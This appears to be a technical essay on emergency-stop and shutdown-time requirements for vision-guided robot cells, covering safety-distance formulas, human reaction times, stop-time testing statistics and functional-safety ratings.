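ISO's standard for emergency stops and the Machinery Regulation both require that a reset not restart the machine. Techman Robot tells users to confirm that no hazard remains before they release the emergency stop button. After a Category 2 stop, however, OSHA accepts that a robot may resume automatically if the system can verify that nobody is in the protected space. The worker's safety then depends on the sensors that detect people.

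An emergency stop also does not protect someone doing repairs. ISO notes that it does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up, since a colleague on the far side of the cell could reset the button and start the arm. In another of OSHA's examples, a worker accidentally switched on the power while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. Anyone working inside the cell should first isolate its power and lock the switch.

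Unlike an ordinary machine, an arm guided by a vision system can restart toward a target that its network chose before the stop. That target may be out of date, because the worker may have taken parts out of the bin or leaned across it while the arm was stopped. The restart requirement should make the software discard any waiting targets and take a new image before the arm moves. Neither step needs a tight time limit, but a slow or awkward procedure adds risk because people in a hurry skip steps. OSHA lists pressure to resume production among the sources of robot accidents.

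## How the time limit is derived

An intervention protects someone only if it finishes before the harm would occur. Any limit on shutdown time therefore has to satisfy an inequality:

intervention time + margin < available time

Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, propose that anyone certifying an autonomous system should demand proof of this inequality for every hazard, over a range of scenarios. Intervention time includes noticing the danger and deciding to act, so the limit on shutdown time is whatever remains after subtracting them:

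shutdown limit = available time − time to notice − time to decide and press − margin

In the earlier example, the arm reaches the worker's hand in 1.2 seconds, and the worker needs 0.9 seconds to notice the danger and press the button. With a margin of 0.1 seconds, that leaves 0.2 seconds for the shutdown, so a half-second limit is too long. A half-second limit is short enough only if the arm takes at least 1.5 seconds to reach the hand.

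If the arm could reach the hand in 0.8 seconds, the formula would give −0.2 seconds, and no brake could be fast enough. The maker would have to move the trays, slow the arm or find a trigger that doesn't depend on the worker. In the original example, halving the arm's speed would double the time it takes to reach the hand from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds, which would raise the permitted shutdown time from 0.2 to 1.4 seconds. The slower arm would also need less time to brake.

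These times vary. A worker who usually presses the button within 0.9 seconds may take twice as long when a colleague is talking. Sherry and Bashatah therefore count the share of interventions that finish too late and treat less than 0.1% as acceptable. Whether that is strict enough depends on how often the worker has to intervene to avoid an injury. At a rate of 0.1%, a late intervention would occur about every 19 years if the worker had to intervene once a week, but about every six weeks if interventions were needed hourly in a cell that runs day and night.

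### Light curtains and the safety-distance formula

When a light curtain triggers the stop, nobody has to notice or decide anything. The available time is then the time a person takes to get from the beams to the arm, which depends on where the curtain stands. ISO 13855, the standard on placing safeguards, turns the inequality into a minimum distance. Pilz gives the formula in the 2024 edition as:

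S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

- S is the separation distance between the safeguard and the hazard zone, which may not be less than 100 millimetres.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches: 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm.
- T is the overall system response time, which includes braking.
- D<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance, or how far a body part can get past the safeguard before triggering it.
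- Z is a supplement for the particular application, for example to allow for measurement error or for brakes that weaken with age.

At walking speed, a response time of half a second alone costs 0.8 metres. The reaching distance depends on the curtain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), which uses the older form of the formula, gives the allowance as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of object that the curtain can detect. For a curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres, this comes to 128 millimetres. With that allowance and an illustrative supplement of 50 millimetres, the distances for the robot cell would be:

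| Overall response time | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.38 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.50 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.66 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.98 m |
| 0.8 s | 1.46 m |

The first row uses the speed of a reaching hand. If this gives a distance above half a metre, the standard permits a recalculation at walking speed, as long as the result is at least half a metre. Beyond half a metre, each extra tenth of a second moves the curtain back by 16 centimetres.

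A designer can also use the formula in reverse. If a wall leaves room for only 0.7 metres between the curtain and the arm, the response time can be at most (0.70 − 0.18) / 1.6, or about 0.33 seconds. With 1.5 metres of free floor, the limit for the same arm rises to about 0.83 seconds. The time limit therefore depends as much on the floor plan as on the robot, and a factory with more space can use slower, cheaper brakes.

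The result is reliable only if the assumed approach speed is. ISO describes its speeds as proven in practice, but the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, so a worker who trips could reach the arm before it stops. It also does not cover objects that the machine throws, and its list of safeguards does not include emergency stop buttons. The formula can justify half a second for the light curtain, but for the button the maker has to use the inequality and estimate how long the worker takes.

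The basic formula also assumes a stationary hazard. For moving hazards, the 2024 edition adds the distance the hazard travels before the stop is complete. This matters for humanoid robots, which can walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that such a robot's stopping time also depends on its balance software and where it is in its stride. No certified maximum exists for that time, so the paper uses the longest measured stopping time and does not present the resulting distance as certified.

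### Speed and separation monitoring

A light curtain stops the arm as soon as someone crosses it, even if the arm is moving slowly or is at the far side of the bin. Speed and separation monitoring instead tracks how far away the person is and adjusts the arm's speed so that the arm can always stop in time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops if the person enters the protective field.

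The rules for this method used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the old and new robot safety standards in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 makes the distance formulas binding. According to ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), the Slovak edition, European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The new edition of ISO 10218-2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, as ISO (2025) explains, only an application can be collaborative, since the same arm may be safe with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife. The new edition still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, so a team that follows both robot and safeguard standards has to check which distance formula applies.

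The required distance now includes the arm's own movement. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* writes it out for constant human speed and even braking, which in words is:

distance = human speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot speed × reaction time + ½ × robot speed × braking time + allowances

The factor of one half appears because an arm that brakes evenly averages half its original speed while stopping. The allowances cover reach and errors in measuring where the person and the arm are.

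Suppose the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.10 seconds and braking takes 0.32 seconds. The worker covers 0.67 metres in that time and the arm covers 0.26. With 0.2 metres of allowances, they have to start 1.13 metres apart. If the arm moves at half the speed, braking takes 0.16 seconds and the required distance falls to 0.71 metres. Most of this reduction comes from the worker having less time to walk.

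A controller can solve the same equation for speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard version as:

v<sub>max</sub> = √(v<sub>h</sub>² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v<sub>h</sub>

Here v<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed, a the arm's deceleration, T the reaction time, d the present distance and C the minimum distance to keep. With their values (v<sub>h</sub> = 1.6 metres per second, a = 2.5 metres per second squared, T = 0.15 seconds and C = 0.25 metres), the arm may approach at 1.4 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away, but at less than 0.6 metres per second at 1 metre. At about half a metre, it must stand still. A specification for this kind of cell cannot set a single stopping time, because the permitted time changes as the person moves.

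Reaction time is a particular problem when a neural network has to find the person. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the delay between a flash of light and the arm slowing for four kinds of vision network. The delay was longest when the light flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. They measured each network for 300 seconds, which is enough to compare networks but too short to establish a worst case. Their system also slowed the arm without stopping it, and they present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

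### Process plants and road vehicles

Process plants base deadlines on the process safety time, which is the time from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event if the protective system does nothing. If a reactor would burst 60 seconds after its cooling failed, its process safety time is 60 seconds. Under a common rule of thumb, the protective system has half of that time, or 30 seconds, to detect the failure and finish closing the feed valve.

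For cars, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 uses the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, simulated steering faults that made a car drift off a bend. In one version, the car would leave the road after 4.7 seconds if nobody steered, so that would be the interval for that fault.

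Both methods measure time from a failure. This works badly for the robot arm, because its network can choose a wrong target when nothing has failed. The maker has to measure from the hazardous condition instead, such as the moment the arm turns towards the hand.

### How long people take to intervene

Drivers of partly automated cars are among the best-studied people who supervise an automated system. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it meets a situation it cannot handle, then asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers and counted the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. But the takeover is not finished at that point. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed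 540 takeovers in two stages, first until the driver pressed a button and then until the driver had regained control.

| Evidence | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 520 cases from the literature, cited by Liang and colleagues | 2.72 s | Study means from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, cited by Liang and colleagues | 1.14 s | Manufacturer means from 0.83 to 3.10 s |
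| 540 takeovers, until the button press | 3.12 s | Single times from 1.95 to 5.55 s |
| The same 540, from the press to regaining control | 3.89 s | Single times from 0.05 to 21.20 s |

The averages understate the problem because some drivers take much longer than the mean. If a designer allowed only the mean time, many of these slower drivers would still be assessing the situation when the time ran out. Liang and colleagues also warn that times measured in driving simulators can differ substantially from times in real cars.

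Most of these studies measure response time from an alarm, so they leave out the time a person needs to notice that something is wrong. Mole and colleagues studied faults without an alarm. Their participants watched an automated car take a bend in a simulator and pulled a paddle to take over. In some parts of the experiment, they also counted target letters they heard. How long drivers took to respond, and how much that time varied, depended on the severity of the fault and on whether they had this second task. A model fitted to the results predicted many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

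Earlier laboratory studies that Mole and colleagues cite found that people responded to obvious silent faults within about one to two seconds. A factory worker would probably take longer. Participants in Mole and colleagues' experiment knew that their task was to keep the car on the road, each trial lasted only 15 seconds, and every trial contained a fault, though sometimes a negligible one. The worker beside the robot is also loading trays, and may go for months without seeing the arm do anything dangerous.

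Aviation has a similar problem. American guidance for flight tests assumes that a pilot takes one second to detect a malfunction and three seconds to react. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three seconds to a 1968 document, written when crews watched their autopilots constantly. They add that test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond, while pilots on ordinary flights don't expect a fault.

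A half-second limit on the whole intervention is therefore unrealistic if a person has to make the decision. The lowest study mean among the 520 cases is 0.69 seconds, which excludes the time the machine takes to stop. A person can press a button in about a quarter of a second if their finger is already on it and they are waiting for a known light to come on. The worker in the robot cell needs longer because they have to recognise an unusual movement among thousands of normal ones, walk to the button or reach for it, and accept the consequences of being wrong.

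Some products nevertheless give people about that long. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations at the limits of their automation. When the cars drifted out of their lane, one had issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds earlier, and the other 0.47 seconds earlier. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have been too late, even if the car had responded to the steering wheel instantly.

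### Automatic triggers, alarms and workload

Hazards that develop within a second or two need an automatic stop, because a person would usually press the button too late. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a shutdown time of 0.5 seconds and a margin of 0.1 seconds, the available time would have to be more than 3.3 seconds, and slow responders would still be late. A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second travels more than 3 metres in that time, which is further than many arms can reach. The button is still useful as a backup for slower hazards and for those the sensors miss.

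Faster human reactions or better brakes cannot prevent every accident. Sherry and Bashatah analysed crashes of vehicles with some automation, including ten rear-end crashes with usable data. In three of the ten, the driver could have avoided the collision by braking harder. In the other seven, the driver would have had to brake at more than 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so they class intervention as impossible. Only a lower speed or earlier detection could have helped in those seven, and a requirement on shutdown time would have addressed neither.

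An alarm can shorten the time a person takes to notice, but it is hard to time well. Many studies give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too short for most drivers in real conditions. The time budgets recommended in the studies range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies where Liang and colleagues could separate takeover time from buffer, the recommended budget allowed an average of 2.65 seconds for the takeover and another 6 seconds of buffer. On those figures, the margin in the inequality should be more than twice as long as the response.

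More warning time isn't always better. A driver who is asked to take over long before anything looks wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Drivers also tend to respond more slowly when they have more time, although they usually drive better afterwards. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* varied the gap between a first and a second warning, and drivers took over faster with gaps of 5 or 7 seconds than with 3 or 9. So if the maker of the robot cell measures response times without an alarm and then adds one, it can't assume that the worker will gain all the extra seconds.

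Workload matters too, though researchers disagree on how much. Mole and colleagues cite studies in which a second task slowed drivers down, but also a meta-analysis in which tasks that involved only listening made little difference. Loading trays occupies the eyes and hands, so it is probably among the more harmful tasks. Sherry and Bashatah estimate the time for each step of a procedure partly from how clear its cue is. Their scale runs from a plainly labelled signal in the field of view to a step the operator must remember without any cue. A lamp on the arm that lights when the arm leaves its normal path would move the worker towards the clear end of the scale, but a message on a screen behind the worker would help very little.

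### One limit for every hazard, or one for each

A universal limit would be easier to enforce. It would also let buyers compare robot cells and let workers know what to expect when they move between cells. It would be harder to manipulate, too, because a maker who derives a separate limit can justify slow brakes by claiming that the worker notices danger in 0.3 seconds, and the inspector may have no evidence to the contrary.

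But a universal limit is wrong for most of the hazards it covers. In the robot cell, the arm might need a limit of 0.2 seconds, while a slow conveyor could safely take 1.4. A universal limit of half a second would leave the worker exposed to the arm and make the factory pay for conveyor brakes it doesn't need. The time people need to recognise a fault can also vary for a single machine. Sherry and Bashatah quote aviation guidance that allows pilots three seconds to recognise a failure in cruise, one second on approach and none in the last moments of landing, because pilots watch more closely as the ground gets nearer. For cars, Liang and colleagues cite a finding that seven seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 kilometres per hour but was too long at 80.

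The case for separate limits is stronger, and it need not leave the tester with dozens of numbers. ISO already requires a separation distance for each hazard zone behind a safeguard and then uses the largest. Time limits could work the same way, with one derived for each hazard and the shortest applied to any stop function that covers them all. A universal limit could still serve as a ceiling for similar machines, to catch makers whose assumptions are too generous. The time allowed for noticing the hazard most needs checking, because makers can measure how long the brakes take but often have to guess how quickly a worker will notice.

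One early proposal avoids time limits and rates the conditions for intervention. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, assess whether operators could intervene in time by four indicators:

- The time delay between the AI's output and its effect, as an order of magnitude such as seconds or hours.
- Observability, from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings anyone can follow.
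- Human attention, as the time an operator spends monitoring the system each day or the time between checks.
- Correctability, from 0 for a failure nobody can correct to 5 for one that is trivial to correct. An AI that people can switch off without disrupting anything else scores high.

The robot arm would have a delay of seconds, low observability because of the neural network, and high correctability if a stop does no harm. Its attention score would depend on whether a worker loading trays counts as monitoring the arm. The ratings can't produce a time limit, because hazards that take 1.2 and 9 seconds to cause harm both count as "seconds". The proposal also has no rule for combining the four indicators into a pass or fail. The ratings do show where a fast shutdown would be wasted, for example on a system with an observability of 0.

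### The cost of stopping too fast or too often

A longer stop is more dangerous, but setting the limit as low as the hardware allows also creates risks, because the arm has to brake harder. An arm that stops from 1 metre per second in 0.32 seconds decelerates at about 3 metres per second squared. If it stops in 0.1 seconds, it decelerates at 10 metres per second squared, roughly the acceleration of gravity, and the gripper has to resist a sideways force about equal to the weight of the part. If the part slips, it flies towards whatever is in front of the arm, possibly the worker. The gears, brakes and mountings bear the same forces, and if they wear out sooner, the arm may gradually take longer to stop.

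It is usually better to slow the arm before it has to stop. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that this suits workplaces where people often just walk past, because the arm can slow down while they are near instead of stopping.

Frequent stops reduce a robot's output. Parma and colleagues ran a robot arm through 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work, using the same recording of a person's movements for each controller. The arm completed 41 laps with the standard speed formula and 789 with a controller that also predicted the person's movement and let the arm leave its path slightly. The gap would presumably be smaller in a cell where people come near the arm less often. In a test of the second controller on a real arm, the arm sometimes kept moving towards the person while the predicted distance was below the permitted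 minimum, because it could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would reduce the gain in laps.

Other systems lose much less. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stop zone made of spheres around the robot's links that grow with the robot's speed. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety stops. Bricher and Müller report cycle times up to 15% shorter than with conventional safety technology in a screwing task, though they had few participants and repetitions.

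False stops add to these losses, and a sensitive detector can produce many of them. Suppose a vision system checks for people ten times a second, or 288,000 times in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly detects a person once in 100,000 checks, the arm stops about three extra times per shift. With a ten-minute restart, that is half an hour of lost production. The maker could require two detections in a row before the arm stops, which would remove most of the false stops if the errors were independent. But the second check takes another 0.1 seconds, which adds 16 centimetres to the separation distance at walking speed. If the time limit is too short for a second check, the factory has to accept the false stops.

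People who lose half an hour a day to a safety device may tape over a sensor, bridge a switch or ask a technician to make the detector less sensitive. Hartmann and colleagues list a new annex in ISO 10218-2 on manual loading stations, which includes guidance on preventing this. The guidance applies closely to a worker who loads trays beside an arm, but locks and hidden switches only make a device harder to defeat, and the worker still has a reason to defeat it. A light curtain that stops the arm in 0.4 seconds protects nobody once someone has bridged its output, while one that takes 0.6 seconds and stands 32 centimetres further back may stay in use for years.

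## How shutdown time is tested in industry

After the maker of the robot cell sets a half-second limit, a tester must check whether the arm meets it. Factories use a stop-time measuring device, which starts a timer at the stop signal and stops it when the machine is still. A stopwatch would be too inaccurate, because the tester's reaction time would be about half as long as the limit. For presses, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* says that anyone deciding where to put a safeguard must use a stop-time measuring device.

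Before the first stop, the test plan should fix the software versions, the gripper, when timing starts and ends, the number of stops and the decision rule. Otherwise someone can look at the results and then pick the reading that passes.

### Instruments and clocks

The measured shutdown time depends on where the tester connects the measuring device. ANSI's *Performance Criteria for Safeguarding* (2010), an American machine-safety standard, describes the options. A device connected to the control system's output measures only how long the machine takes to stop. A device connected to the input also measures the control system's reaction time. Some devices have a plunger or flag that presses the button or interrupts the beam as a person would, so they also include the safeguard's own delay. In the earlier example of a 0.52-second shutdown, a device on the safety controller's output would miss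 the first 0.06 seconds, and the cell would pass with a measured time of 0.46 seconds.

A test of the whole shutdown must record the button's contacts, the arm's movement, the motor supply and the lamp. If one recorder logs all of these signals, they share a clock. If the robot and a camera each keep their own time, the tester has to align the two records, and an error of 0.02 seconds can change whether an arm that stops in 0.49 seconds passes. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where the robot and the infrared cameras counted seconds from different, unknown moments. The cameras could also misplace a target by up to 5.3 centimetres, which an arm moving at 2 metres per second covers in 0.027 seconds.

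A careful tester subtracts the possible timing error from the limit. If the limit is 0.5 seconds and the timing may be off by 0.01 seconds, the measured stop must take no more than 0.49 seconds.

Sometimes the tester cannot see inside the robot's controller at all. Szabo and colleagues got round this by measuring where the robot stopped instead of when. They drove it along a straight rail past a light-beam sensor that responded in 0.3 milliseconds, and repeated the run at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. The distance the robot travels after the signal is:

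stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The distance travelled before braking grows in proportion to speed, and the braking distance grows with its square, so a curve fitted to the stopping positions separates them. The robot reacted in 0.113 seconds and braked at 5 metres per second squared. When the team replaced the light beam with the laser scanners that would detect people in use, detection added 0.251 seconds, so timing the robot alone would have missed more than two thirds of the delay before braking.

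### Worst-case speed, load and position

Robot makers publish stopping data, but a buyer can't simply copy it into the test report. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard calls for data at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and extension (27 combinations), but only if the robot lacks safety functions that limit its stopping time or distance. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions*, which follows the 2011 edition, gives data for category 0 stops (immediate removal of power) only at maximum speed, load and extension, and for category 1 stops (controlled braking first) at each of the three levels.

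These figures come from simpler movements than a bin-picking arm makes. In an ABB specification, reproduced on ManualsLib as *Robot stopping distances and times*, only one axis moves at a time, and ABB warns that a stop can take longer when several move together. ABB also notes, on another ManualsLib page, that the distance for a category 0 stop can vary with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints, so two arms of the same model may stop over different distances.

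Testers must also trigger the stop at a dangerous moment. American rules for presses call for measuring stopping time with the crankshaft at about 90 degrees, and ANSI notes that stopping time at the end of a cycle usually differs from stopping time during the hazardous part. For the robot cell, the tester should trigger the stop while the arm is swinging towards the trays at full speed. Triggering it electrically at a set point on the path makes the trials comparable. The trigger should include a random delay of a few hundredths of a second, because if the stop signal always arrives at the same point in the controller's cycle, the trials may miss the slowest case.

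A robot that stops in time at moderate speed may not do so at full speed. Szabo and colleagues pushed a mannequin on a wheeled platform towards a robot that was moving back and forth, and checked whether the robot stopped before the two came too close. It did at 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, but at 2.0 it was still moving when the mannequin reached the boundary. The team suggested that this might be due to errors in locating the mannequin, which would also put a person at risk.

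### How many stops, and which statistic

Testers usually measure ten stops, but the rules differ on which value to use. According to Pilz, testers who measure the response time under the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the safeguard standard, use the highest of ten values. ISHN's *Measuring devices keep equipment in a safe performance mode* describes American practice, in which testers take at least ten measurements and use the mean.

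Suppose ten stops of the robot arm take an average of 0.41 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 0.025 seconds, and the slowest takes 0.45 seconds. Four rules for working out the arm's stopping time from these results give four different figures.

| Rule | Figure | Verdict | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.41 s | Pass | The average stop is on time |
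| Highest of ten | 0.45 s | Pass | None of these ten stops was late |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 0.485 s | Pass | About 99.9% of stops are faster than this, provided the times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the ten stops gave its exact mean and spread |
| One-sided tolerance bound | 0.51 s | Fail | With 95% confidence, at least 99% of stops are faster than this, provided the times follow a normal distribution |

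The tolerance bound is 0.41 + 3.98 × 0.025. If the tester knew the true mean and standard deviation, a factor of 2.33 would cover 99% of stops. The factor of 3.98 is larger because the ten measured stops may happen to have been quick or unusually consistent. With so few stops, the true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 0.041 seconds.

The arm fails this rule because ten trials are too few to be confident that 99% of stops will be on time, though the best estimate is still that 99% take less than 0.47 seconds. With 20 stops and the same mean and standard deviation, the factor would fall to about 3.3 and the bound to 0.49 seconds, and the arm would pass. The stricter rule therefore gives the maker a reason to test more, unlike rules based on the mean or the mean plus three standard deviations.

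Confidence about an average is easily mistaken for confidence about individual stops. Szabo and colleagues add 0.019 seconds to their reaction time for 99.9% confidence, and describe such a margin as covering 99.9% of events. But they calculated it from the uncertainty of the fitted curve, so it covers the average reaction time, and an individual reaction can be slower. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) makes a more serious error. It concludes that a timely stop "can be guaranteed" because the average stopping times over 20 entries into a danger zone were shorter than the time to a collision. Those stopping times also leave out how long the system took to see the person, because the clock started only when the system reported the detection.

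The tolerance bound can also be misleading, because it assumes that stopping times follow a bell curve, and they may not. The arm described earlier, which took 0.2 seconds in 95% of stops and 1.5 seconds in the rest, would have a 60% chance of completing ten trials with no slow stops. From those ten nearly identical times, the tester would calculate a bound close to 0.2 seconds, even though one stop in 20 takes 1.5 seconds.

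Counting passes avoids any assumption about the curve. If 5% of stops were late, the chance of 59 on-time stops in a row would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. A tester who sees 59 passes in 59 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops comply. The same calculation gives the 299 trials for 99% in the earlier criterion, and 2,995 for 99.9%. Ten passes out of ten support a claim of only 74%, and the highest-of-ten rule supports no more than that without further assumptions. A team that wants to tolerate one late stop has to decide this before testing, and needs 93 trials for the 95% claim.

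The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. Fifty-nine stops in one afternoon, on one arm with warm brakes, are closer to a single trial than to 59 independent ones as evidence of how quickly arms will stop over the coming year. Spreading the stops over cold starts, different days and several arms takes little extra effort and makes the claim more believable.

Albertini and colleagues' method for AI products belongs to the same family. It resamples the test results to get an interval and an index. Their cargo-deck system was right on 35 of 42 images, or 83%, against a requirement of 70%. The interval ran from 71% to 93% and the index was 1.12, so they judged the company could consider deployment but should keep monitoring. A credit card fraud detector caught 99.1% of frauds against a requirement of 98%, with an index of 1.98. For a product with an acceptable error rate above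 zero, this method is much better than reporting only the average.

This method does not work for a stop button, though. If all 59 stops are on time, every resample is also 100% on time, so the interval has zero width and the index requires division by zero. Albertini and colleagues also draw test cases in the proportions found in normal use, whereas a stop test should concentrate on the worst conditions. One of the four practitioners they interviewed made a similar point about fraud, where it can help to include rare cases more often than they normally occur.

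### Acceptance, sign-off and retests

A buyer typically sees the test twice. The factory acceptance test is done at the maker's premises before delivery, when a weak brake is still cheap to replace. The site acceptance test is done after installation, with the real parts, cables, floor mounting and network traffic. It makes sense to run the long series of stops at the maker's premises and a shorter series on site in the worst condition. If the site times are clearly longer, the earlier results no longer apply to the cell and the tester has to repeat the long series.

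Calculation can replace some measurements. Pilz (2026), on a page advertising its measuring service, says that ISO 13855 calls for measured data rather than theoretical values, but in its guide to the standard the company says that calculation is also acceptable for new machinery. Measurement is still worthwhile for a robot cell, because the calculation depends on suppliers' figures from tests of simpler movements.

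The sign-off record should keep every individual time, not just a "pass", along with the software versions and the arm's serial number, so that the next tester can compare results. Stopping times change, and Pilz lists brake wear, mechanical degradation, control faults and changes in tooling, load or speed among the causes. Rockford Systems' *Machine Safeguarding Services* recommends a test at least once a year and whenever someone services the brakes. Rockford sells such tests, but a yearly test is reasonable for a brake that stops a heavy arm many times a day.

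A stopping performance monitor can detect wear between tests by timing the machine's stops in operation and reacting when one takes too long. ANSI gives the example of a monitor set 5% above the normal stopping time, and requires the designer to add that 5% when placing the safeguard. For an arm that normally stops in 0.41 seconds, the monitor would react at 0.43 seconds, and the light curtain would have to be about 3 centimetres further back.

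Software can change faster than brakes do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that outside suppliers may update a model without the system owner's control, so nobody can assume that the approved configuration stays the same. If the supplier of the vision network sends an update overnight, the factory's staff have to know whether the network plays any part in the stop. If it does, the stopping times measured before the update no longer count as evidence. Otherwise, a short check that the arm's speed and the load on shared computers are unchanged should be enough.

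### What timing trials miss

A robot cell can pass 299 stop tests and still contain a fault that appears once a year. To allow for a single failure, Epson's *Appendix C*, part of a robot manual, requires the user to add 500 milliseconds to the stopping time in its graphs and to assume that each axis travels until it hits its mechanical stop. An arm that normally stops in 0.41 seconds would then need 0.91 seconds.

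Testers look for such cases by fault injection. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026), a design study for a wheeled robot, proposes six faults to inject: stale commands, loss of the receiver, low voltage, sensor dropout, inconsistent readings from the wheel encoders, and a controller reset. For each, the tester would record the time to detect the fault and the actual stopping motion, because slow detection and slow braking need different repairs.

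The usual defence against lost communication is a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine unless new messages keep resetting it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* tested one by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the wired link and stopping the safety controller, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Most of that range is too slow for a half-second limit, and 12 passes only support a success rate of at least about 78% at 95% confidence. The trials do show that the watchdog works for four different causes of lost communication, which ordinary button presses don't test.

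A watchdog that checks only whether messages arrive can detect a vision program that goes silent, but not one that hangs while the link keeps repeating its last message. Each message therefore needs a counter or timestamp that has to change, and the tester should replay old messages to see whether the controller rejects them.

Overload and unlucky timing can produce delays that rarely appear in ordinary trials. Suppose a stop signal passes through three devices that check for messages every 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds, each on its own schedule. The signal waits 45 milliseconds on average, and up to 90 if it just misses all three checks. Ten random trials have about a 7% chance of including a delay of more than 80 milliseconds, and 59 trials have about a one-in-three chance.

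Worst-case timing analysis adds up the longest possible delays instead of waiting for them to coincide in a test. For software, engineers look for the longest path through the code and the longest time that other programs could keep the processor busy. This is manageable for a small safety controller that repeats a fixed cycle, but much harder for a neural network on a shared graphics processor. Sharing a processor can delay even simple stop software. In the tests by Szabo and colleagues, the robot reacted slowly because its controller ran the stop function as a background task.

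### Performance levels and integrity levels

A stopping time only describes cases where the stop works. Two families of standards rate the chance that it won't. ISO 13849, for machine controls, has performance levels from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. Both set limits on the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the safety function unable to do its job. The last column of the table shows how much failure-free testing would support each limit at 95% confidence if testing were the only evidence.

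| Performance level | Matching integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | At that limit, one failure in | Failure-free test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years | 34 years |
| c | 1 | 3 in 1 million | 38 years | 114 years |
| d | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 114 years | 342 years |
| e | 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1,140 years | 3,420 years |

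ISO's emergency stop standard requires at least performance level c. Measuring the rate of dangerous failures by testing would take too long, so engineers calculate it from how long the parts last, whether a second channel can take over, what share of faults the controller detects, and how well the design prevents one cause from disabling both channels. Software mistakes don't result from wear, so the standards prescribe methods for developing and reviewing the software.

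A fast stop can still be rated poorly. An arm with a single relay in its stop circuit may stop in 0.3 seconds every time until the relay's contacts weld together, after which it won't stop at all. A circuit with two monitored relays might take 0.32 seconds, but it would still stop the arm if one relay's contacts welded, and the controller would then prevent a restart until someone replaced that relay. The first design would score better on a test that measured only shutdown time.

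*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* takes as its reference a conventional design in which monitored contactors (heavy-duty relays) cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid robot has no equivalent because it needs power to keep its balance. Although every measured stop succeeded, no failure rate is available yet for its complete stop function.

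### Keeping the network out of the stop path

These ratings explain why industry usually keeps learned models out of the stop circuit. The maker can look up how many operations a relay survives, but nobody has a comparable figure for a neural network, so the calculation could not be completed for a circuit that included one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the general practice as partitioning, in which engineers separate the parts that prevent harm from the parts that do the ordinary work, and keep the first group small and simple.

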